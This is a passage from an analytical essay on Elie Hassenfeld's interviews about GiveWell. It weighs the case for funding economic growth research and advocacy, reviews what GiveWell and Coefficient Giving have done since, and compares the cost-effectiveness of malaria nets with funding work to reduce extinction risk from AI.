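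Wiblin suggested that economists disagree less than outsiders think. Perhaps 70% or 80% of development economists would support various reforms, and following their advice should work better than chance. Pritchett makes a similar point about medicine, where many of the most prescribed drugs work for only a third of patients but are still worth taking. Hassenfeld said he didn't know enough to argue the substance, but thought it would make sense to investigate which countries had not adopted such policies, and why.

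Wiblin then made a more modest claim, that economists at least know what ruins an economy, such as hyperinflation. Hassenfeld replied that the governments making such well-known mistakes are probably the hardest to influence, because their leaders don't have the population's interests at heart. Wiblin said this was probably his biggest concern about the argument, since elites often keep bad policies because better ones would weaken their position. Elections don't necessarily solve the problem. A Brazilian living in Chile commented under the post that Chileans were protesting against the very policies that had made their country rich, and that foreign funders would look like "greedy gringos".

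This is the most damaging objection to the argument itself. The enormous expected benefits depend on the chance that a donor's money changes policy, and more research won't raise that chance much if a government already knows which policies would be better but has reasons not to adopt them. The objection doesn't apply to cases like China, whose leaders wanted growth and sought advice. The argument is therefore much stronger for governments that already want to reform than for poor countries in general.

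Hassenfeld's second objection was that many others were already working on growth, including the World Bank, the IMF, Washington think tanks and academic economists. Wiblin wondered whether the big institutions were too constrained to campaign, which might leave room for an advocacy group that goes to countries on the brink of hyperinflation. Hassenfeld added only that the money would have to come from programmes such as malnutrition treatment and clean water, which already do a lot of good. Hillebrandt and Halstead answer that the number of others in the field should be weighed against the potential gains, which they put at tens of trillions of dollars.

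The evidence since then favours Wiblin. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença (2024) explain in *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, decided to enter the field. They agree that growth is "far from a neglected cause". But a field with hundreds of billions of dollars can still lack a funder that will pay for a small team quickly. The average World Bank project was about $90 million and took 19 months to approve, while most of Open Philanthropy's grants were between $50,000 and $5 million and typically took about a month.

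Hassenfeld's third objection was the risk of harm from pushing a country into a policy with consequences nobody foresaw. Hillebrandt and Halstead reply that critics can't say both that economists have no influence and that their influence is dangerous. That is fair, but Hassenfeld never said economists have no influence. He thought their ideas had almost certainly contributed to growth.

History gives him reason to worry. Pritchett himself cites Latin America's "lost decades" and the slumps in some former Soviet-bloc countries as cases where governments followed recommendations that seemed not to work. In his data, the 20 largest slowdowns cost $35 trillion, more than the $30 trillion gained from the 20 largest accelerations. Nobody knows how much of either was due to economists, but the China calculation counts only a gain. Hillebrandt and Halstead conclude instead that research would be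 worth far more than it cost if it prevented a single error by the IMF or the World Bank. The risk of harm is therefore a reason to lower the estimates and choose grants carefully, but not to rule out growth work.

### Why a dollar of growth is worth less as a country gets richer

Hassenfeld also mentioned a more technical problem, which he credited to a comment Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy left on the post. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so an estimate of growth's benefits should use the logarithm of income, which counts equal percentage gains equally. Going from $500 to $1,000 a year then counts the same as going from $5,000 to $10,000.

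The difference is large over a long boom. South Korea's rise from $1,000 to $32,500 is about five doublings. The last doubling, from $16,250 to $32,500, accounts for more than half of the extra dollars but only about a fifth of the benefit on a logarithmic scale. Hillebrandt and Halstead acknowledge that the later stages of a boom help people who are already better off, but their headline figures are in plain dollars.

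Hassenfeld suspected that this mattered less than his other objections. He is probably right about the Ford Foundation example, because a return of 5,000 to 1 would still be high after a large cut. But in the China example, the economists' advantage would disappear if an average dollar of China's growth did just 15% less good than a dollar of extra income from the Graduation approach. Many of China's gains went to people much better off than the families in Graduation programs.

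### What GiveWell has done since

Hassenfeld called GiveWell's own work on growth "fairly shallow, fairly immature". GiveWell had spoken to Pritchett several times and looked for organisations to fund, but had found nothing it was optimistic about. Hassenfeld told Wiblin that an ideal GiveWell would have spent a year on the question, or paid Hillebrandt and Halstead to look into it. He said he had "absolutely no idea what to give money to" if he wanted to raise growth in a particular country.

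GiveWell had not found a grant, but that is no objection to the argument, because GiveWell had not looked very hard. Growth had been on its list of possible research areas since February 2019, but Catherine, a GiveWell staff member, wrote in reply to the post that GiveWell did not expect to reach the subject in the very near future. She guessed that it would be hard to analyse because growth depends on many things at once, including infrastructure, monetary policy, health and peace. Hillebrandt and Halstead thought that about four person-years of research would be enough to find grants substantially better than GiveWell's top charities.

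GiveWell does not appear to have done that research. Instead, it has expanded its work on household incomes, and set up a small team for this in September 2025. The team's head, Adam Salisbury, describes the work in *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, a GiveWell podcast recorded in May 2026. He expected to give away about $20 million in 2026, a small part of a total that may approach or exceed $1 billion. The team is testing new versions of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, studying whether better schooling raises adult wages, and considering grants for Graduation programmes, which Hillebrandt and Halstead wanted donors to look beyond. It may also pay for advisers to help the Indian government expand a Graduation programme, which would resemble GiveWell's technical assistance in health more than advice on trade or tax policy.

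GiveWell has another team for causes it hasn't historically covered, but the examples in its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) are medical oxygen and clinics that run out of essential medicines.

Salisbury observed that success in trials has carried over to whole countries more for health programmes than for programmes to raise incomes. Trials of vaccines, malaria nets and HIV drugs found large falls in deaths, and death rates fell across whole countries when governments and donors expanded those programmes. Programmes to raise incomes have also done well in trials, but typical incomes have risen much less in places that received a lot of them, such as Uganda and Malawi. This fits Hillebrandt and Halstead's claim that such programmes don't make countries rich, but it is also a good reason for a charity evaluator to prefer health.

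A trial of GiveDirectly's programme in western Kenya made Hassenfeld less sure. Each dollar of cash generated about $2.50 of economic gains, because people spent the money in local businesses. A consultant hired by GiveWell rechecked the data and thought the result was sound. But the area was near a major highway and had idle machines and workers, so businesses could meet the extra demand without raising prices. GiveWell is supporting a trial in a more remote part of Malawi to see whether the same happens there.

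### Coefficient Giving's growth programme

Coefficient Giving has done much more of what Hassenfeld thought an ideal GiveWell would do. It was sceptical at first, then spent two years reading the research, interviewing more than 50 experts and making two trial grants. A $500,000 grant in 2023 allowed Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, to advise the state of Tamil Nadu full-time with a research team. The state, which has 76 million people, adopted two of the team's proposals for its energy market, separating power generation from distribution and renewable generation from thermal. The other grant paid for research and advocacy in Sri Lanka after its economic crisis, which produced 27 policy proposals.

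These grants address Hassenfeld's complaint that he could not think of anything to fund, but they are weaker evidence that growth work does more good than health work. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença expect the Tamil Nadu reforms to lower energy prices and attract investment, but that is a forecast, and the state might have made some of the changes anyway. They also agree with Hassenfeld and Wiblin that politics is more often the obstacle than a lack of knowledge, so their approach is to pay for advice when a government is ready to reform, or when an adviser and a government are an unusually good match.

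The full programme started with plans to spend at least $30 million over three years. That rose to at least $40 million with the Livelihood Impact Fund as a partner, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Economic Growth in LMICs Program* (2025). The new leader, Justin Sandefur, is an economist who spent more than 15 years at the Center for Global Development, a think tank. He called the programme's questions "almost comically big" for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth* lists export manufacturing, energy access, debt relief and trade among the strategies it is exploring. The Gates Foundation is also testing ways to promote growth, according to Cheney's *As aid shrinks, top philanthropies test new ways to spur economic growth* (2025).

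Coefficient Giving still puts far more money into GiveWell's approach. It has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 alone, which is 25 times the minimum budget for the first three years of the growth programme.

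## What Hassenfeld said, and did not say, about longtermism and AI risk

Hassenfeld and Wiblin never discuss longtermism or AI risk in the interview. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Many longtermists want donors to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and they often name advanced AI as a source of it. 80,000 Hours takes these ideas seriously, and its page for the episode advertises a set of other episodes about AI. Neither of Wiblin's two objections was about the far future, though a listener might have expected him to ask why GiveWell stays with malaria nets.

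AI comes up only in passing in Wiblin and Harris's transcript, and not in connection with its dangers. GPT-4 came out the week Wiblin was reading about malnutrition, and he found it staggering that humanity could build such things and still not get enough calories to so many children. Hassenfeld agreed that the world is a crazy place and moved on to malaria and dirty water. Earlier, Wiblin had joked that GiveWell could look up its moral weights in the philosophy literature, and Hassenfeld answered that GPT-7 would have them within a year.

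The interview gives no reason to think that Hassenfeld rejects longtermism or work on AI risk, but a few remarks about GiveWell's methods suggest why such work would fit them badly.

### Two kinds of donor

Hassenfeld told Wiblin that GiveWell serves two groups of donors. One group wants to be confident that its donations do good, and for them GiveWell has its top charities, which he compared to blue-chip shares. When GiveWell explained more clearly that the case for deworming rests on one strong trial with strange results, some of these donors moved their money elsewhere. The other group wants GiveWell to use its judgement and maximise expected value, so that a 10% chance of saving 100 lives counts the same as saving 10 for certain.

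AI risk would not suit the first group. It might suit the second, but Hassenfeld said that even for them GiveWell was not taking "an explicit hits-based giving approach", in which a funder expects most of its grants to fail and hopes that a few enormous successes will make up for the failures.

He also said he personally likes GiveWell's work because he can usually learn within several years what GiveWell got right and wrong. The chlorine dispensers are a good, if embarrassing, example. A grant to prevent extinction offers much less of this feedback. A funder can check whether an AI company adopted a safety test, but if humanity survives, nobody will be able to tell whether the test was the reason. The comparison with AI is an inference from what he said about his temperament, and he did not make it himself. He was discussing the value of hard lives, not AI, when he expressed suspicion of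 counterintuitive philosophy, and he wanted to investigate such ideas rather than dismiss them.

### Long shots

Hassenfeld said more about long shots in Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. AI risk and longtermism don't come up there either, but Greenberg asked why GiveWell, if it cares about expected value, doesn't take more 1% chances of doing an enormous amount of good.

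Hassenfeld replied that GiveWell had no rule against this and would consider such a grant if it saw one. But he thought GiveWell was best at grants with more than roughly a 25% chance of having an impact, and he saw Open Philanthropy as the group looking for hits. He added that people at GiveWell tend to be sceptical, and so "a little bit less likely to believe in the 1% chance of big impact". Still, he expected GiveWell to take more low-confidence bets over time.

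The scepticism comes partly from experience. Hassenfeld said that GiveWell's estimate after a week is almost always much higher than its estimate three months later. He asked Greenberg to imagine a programme that works only if 50 things all go right. The quick estimate assumes that they do. If each has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, the programme has a 61% chance of working. If each has a 95% chance, the programme's chance falls to 8%.

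Greenberg raised a related problem that Karnofsky, GiveWell's other founder, had written about. If you score 100 opportunities with some error and pick the best three, you will tend to pick those you overestimated most. The standard remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average, with a larger adjustment for less certain estimates. Suppose programmes average 5x cash with a standard deviation of 5, and someone estimates a new one at 25x. If the estimate also has a standard error of 5, the best guess is 15x. If the standard error is 50, the best guess is 5.2x. Even for an estimate of 1,000x, with a standard error of 1,000, the best guess is barely above 5x. On this reasoning, a huge but speculative estimate for AI work should have little effect on a donor's decision.

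But the example assumes a bell curve, which makes a 1,000x programme practically impossible from the start. Greenberg suggested that charities may be more like start-ups, where a few do vastly better than the rest. Suppose one grant in 100 does 1,000 times as much good as each of the others. A funder who spreads money equally over all the grants does about 11 times as much good per dollar as an ordinary grant, without knowing which one is the hit. If only one in 10,000 is a hit, the figure is about 1.1 times. The case for hits-based giving therefore depends heavily on how rare hits are.

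Hassenfeld answered that investors can see which start-up became Google and put more money into it, whereas a charity funder often can't tell which grants worked, even afterwards. For extinction risk, a funder can almost never tell. But this only shows that funders will struggle to build on their successes, which might still be large enough to justify the failures.

Hassenfeld's comments to Greenberg about animal welfare may be the best guide to how he would treat AI risk. He takes animal welfare seriously and disavows some dismissive things he wrote about it when he was younger. GiveWell stays out of the field because he doubts it could add much to what Open Philanthropy and the evaluator Animal Charity Evaluators already do. He could think the same about AI risk, although he didn't say so. When Greenberg asked where he would give if GiveWell's charities were off limits, Hassenfeld said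 he would cheat and give to Open Philanthropy. This suggests he doesn't consider its other causes a waste, but it is hardly an endorsement of its AI work, since Open Philanthropy also funded global health.

In *What Does It Mean to Give Well?*, a *New York Times* interview from December 2025, Hassenfeld told Klein (2025) where his habits of mind come from. He said that studying the Talmud taught him how hard it is to know anything, and that at the hedge fund Bridgewater he learned to test an investment idea against past data without tweaking the idea until it fitted. Nobody can test a plan to prevent human extinction that way, but Hassenfeld was explaining how GiveWell began. He gave no verdict on AI risk in this passage or in his remarks to Wiblin and Greenberg.

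### The split with Open Philanthropy

GiveWell's narrow scope is partly the result of a division of labour. GiveWell once investigated global catastrophic risks through GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for giving opportunities beyond its usual charities. The project grew into Open Philanthropy, which became a separate organisation in 2017 and took the work on catastrophic risks with it. Hassenfeld helped to set Open Philanthropy's strategy and oversee its work while running GiveWell, according to his biography in *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*.

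Hassenfeld told Greenberg that if Open Philanthropy didn't exist, it would be great to create it. In his account, the two organisations share most of their values but use different methods. GiveWell investigates deeply and looks for firmer evidence, while Open Philanthropy moves faster and looks for big successes. Greenberg also asked why GiveWell didn't reserve some of its money for each of several moral theories, roughly as Open Philanthropy does. Hassenfeld said it was hard to separate such categories cleanly, and that a fixed share for one of them would force GiveWell to fund things it thought were worse. They were discussing health and income, but a fixed share for the far future would have the same drawback.

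This is the best explanation he has given in these interviews of why GiveWell doesn't work on AI risk. But it doesn't help a donor choose between the two kinds of work, because an organisation can sensibly specialise in malaria even if AI risk is the better cause, just as a good heart surgeon needn't believe that heart disease is the world's worst problem.

The split is also not as clear-cut for donors. Greenberg raised the worry that if Open Philanthropy would have filled GiveWell's funding gaps anyway, a gift to GiveWell just leaves Open Philanthropy with more money. According to Clearer Thinking's transcript, Hassenfeld called this a reasonable concern in February 2022, though he expected GiveWell's needs to outgrow Open Philanthropy's giving within a few years. If that does happen with a gift for malaria nets, the donor may in effect be paying for whatever Open Philanthropy funds next,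 which could include work on AI.

### Karnofsky's argument for nets

Karnofsky did address the longtermist case directly in *The moral value of the far future*, a 2014 GiveWell post, which he wrote before GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated. He was speaking for himself, though he thought most of the staff would agree with most of it, and he did not say what Hassenfeld thought.

Karnofsky accepted that most of the good we do may come from our effects on future generations. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that if humanity settles space, there could be so many future lives that even a small chance of that future outweighs everything else. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in the logic, but he gave the argument only limited weight because it relies on specific predictions about the distant future that are based on little except speculation.

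He then argued that even someone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion might reasonably give to malaria nets. If you see no clear way to make a huge difference to the far future, a small and reliable improvement to the present may be the best you can do for the far future. He thought history supported this. The people who developed the steam engine did more for the 21st century, without planning for it, than almost anyone who deliberately tried to steer the far future. He also thought that people learn more from tangible work than from work with little feedback, and that healthier and richer societies handle catastrophes better.

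The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Successfully preventing a catastrophe leaves no visible result, so lists of history's great achievements will always under-represent such efforts. And the steam engine dates from a time when no technology could kill everyone.

Commenters on GiveWell's post challenged other parts of the argument. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that you can also help the future by saving money for it, which hardly seems speculative. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't write rules for spending money in 100 years that he would trust to reflect his values, and that saving a life today also brings returns over time. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, raised a more serious problem. How good the far future is matters much more than how soon it arrives, and faster progress doesn't clearly make it better. If some technologies are dangerous, speeding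 up progress in general could bring the danger closer. So although nets save children now, the claim that they are also good for the far future needs a separate defence.

The point about learning has held up better. Karnofsky said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, two early advocates of work on AI risk, had suggested that the greatest benefit of supporting GiveWell's top charities might have been helping GiveWell learn and gain influence. GiveWell's growth did help produce Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of work on AI risk. But that is only one case, and nobody who donated for bed nets in 2010 could have counted on it.

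Karnofsky called catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropy, and thought that people who understood a risky project well should go ahead with it. He never claimed that everyone should prefer nets. He followed his own advice, stepping back from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI risk and joining the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His career is a reason not to quote the 2014 post as his final view on where money should go.

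### The $400 billion comparison

The case for working on extinction risk doesn't need Bostrom's vast future populations. About 8 billion people are alive today. Cutting the chance of extinction in their lifetimes by 1 percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation. At Hassenfeld's rough figure of $5,000 a life, GiveWell's charities would need $400 billion to save as many. So if $400 billion could buy that 1-point cut, it would do about as well as malaria nets without counting a single future person, and any lower price would beat them. (The average person has fewer years left than a small child does, so the fair price is somewhat below $400 billion.)

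GiveWell couldn't spend $400 billion at that rate. It estimates that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, so 80 million lives is about 18 years' worth of those deaths, and the ones that are cheapest to prevent would run out early. But no donor is choosing how to spend $400 billion, so a smaller comparison is more useful. A billion dollars spent on nets saves about 200,000 lives. To match that, a billion dollars of work on AI risk would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000.

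This sounds easy, and many people who work on AI risk think they can do far better. Suppose one of them estimates that a billion dollars would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is 8 million lives at $125 each, or 40 times as many as nets would save for the same money. Hassenfeld's experience suggests that the estimate would shrink if GiveWell looked into it. GiveWell multiplied part of its deworming estimate by 0.1, one of its harshest discounts. Even that discount would leave AI work four times as cost-effective as nets, so general scepticism about early estimates is not enough to settle the matter.

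The 0.1 is harder to justify. With deworming, GiveWell was discounting the result of a randomised trial, but no trial, or even a record of past extinctions avoided, shows what a billion dollars does to the risk from AI. The money could also increase the risk, for example if safety research helps companies to build powerful systems sooner. If there is a 60% chance that the billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it raises it by as much, the expected cut is 0.02 points, still eight times as good as nets. At 50–50 the expected benefit is zero. Hassenfeld worried about unintended harm when he discussed advice on economic growth, and there is more reason to worry about it here because a mistake that led to extinction could not be corrected.

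So the dispute has less to do with longtermism than it seems. Someone who gives no weight to future people can still think AI risk is the better cause. Doubting that anyone knows how to buy even a 1-in-40,000 reduction in risk is also consistent with caring a great deal about future people. That reduction is so small that it is hard to be confident well-chosen work on a serious risk would fail to achieve it, which somewhat weakens the case for doubt. But GiveWell usually asks for much stronger evidence than the difficulty of ruling out an effect.

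### AI money for malaria nets

AI may affect GiveWell sooner through its donors. In July 2026 GiveWell wrote that it expected "substantial new philanthropic resources in the coming years" and was working towards giving several times $1 billion a year. It didn't say where the money would come from. Coefficient Giving didn't name AI fortunes either when it raised its commitment that month, but the commentary *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* takes it to have meant them.

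Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts that at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Nobody knows how much of it will go to global health.

In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to hand out 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo over three years. GiveWell estimates that this will prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each, and that the grant is roughly 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, still recommends GiveWell to most donors. But he sees a reasonable case for moving some donations from global health to other causes, because effective altruism's biggest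 funder of global health now has so much to spend. Lewars points out that he runs a fund and an advisory business that compete for such donors.

GiveWell's July post doesn't discuss whether advanced AI changes what its grants achieve. Its research plans for 2026 treat AI mainly as a tool for jobs such as literature reviews, and include tracking how well AI does GiveWell's own work. Some of the benefits GiveWell counts come decades later, when the children it helps are working adults in an economy that AI may have transformed. In 2022 Hassenfeld told Greenberg that about a third of the estimated benefit of malaria programmes came from such long-run effects. If that share still holds and AI eliminated all of those effects, the Congo grant would fall from 16x to about 11x, still well above the 6x bar. The estimate for deworming would fall much more, since nearly all of its benefit is higher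 adult income.

Even a serious risk of extinction would only slightly weaken the case for malaria nets considered on its own. If there were a 10% chance that AI killed everyone soon, the expected value of saving a child's life today would fall by at most about 10%. The risk matters to a donor mainly because it makes trying to prevent extinction more valuable, so the question is again whether anyone knows how to prevent it.
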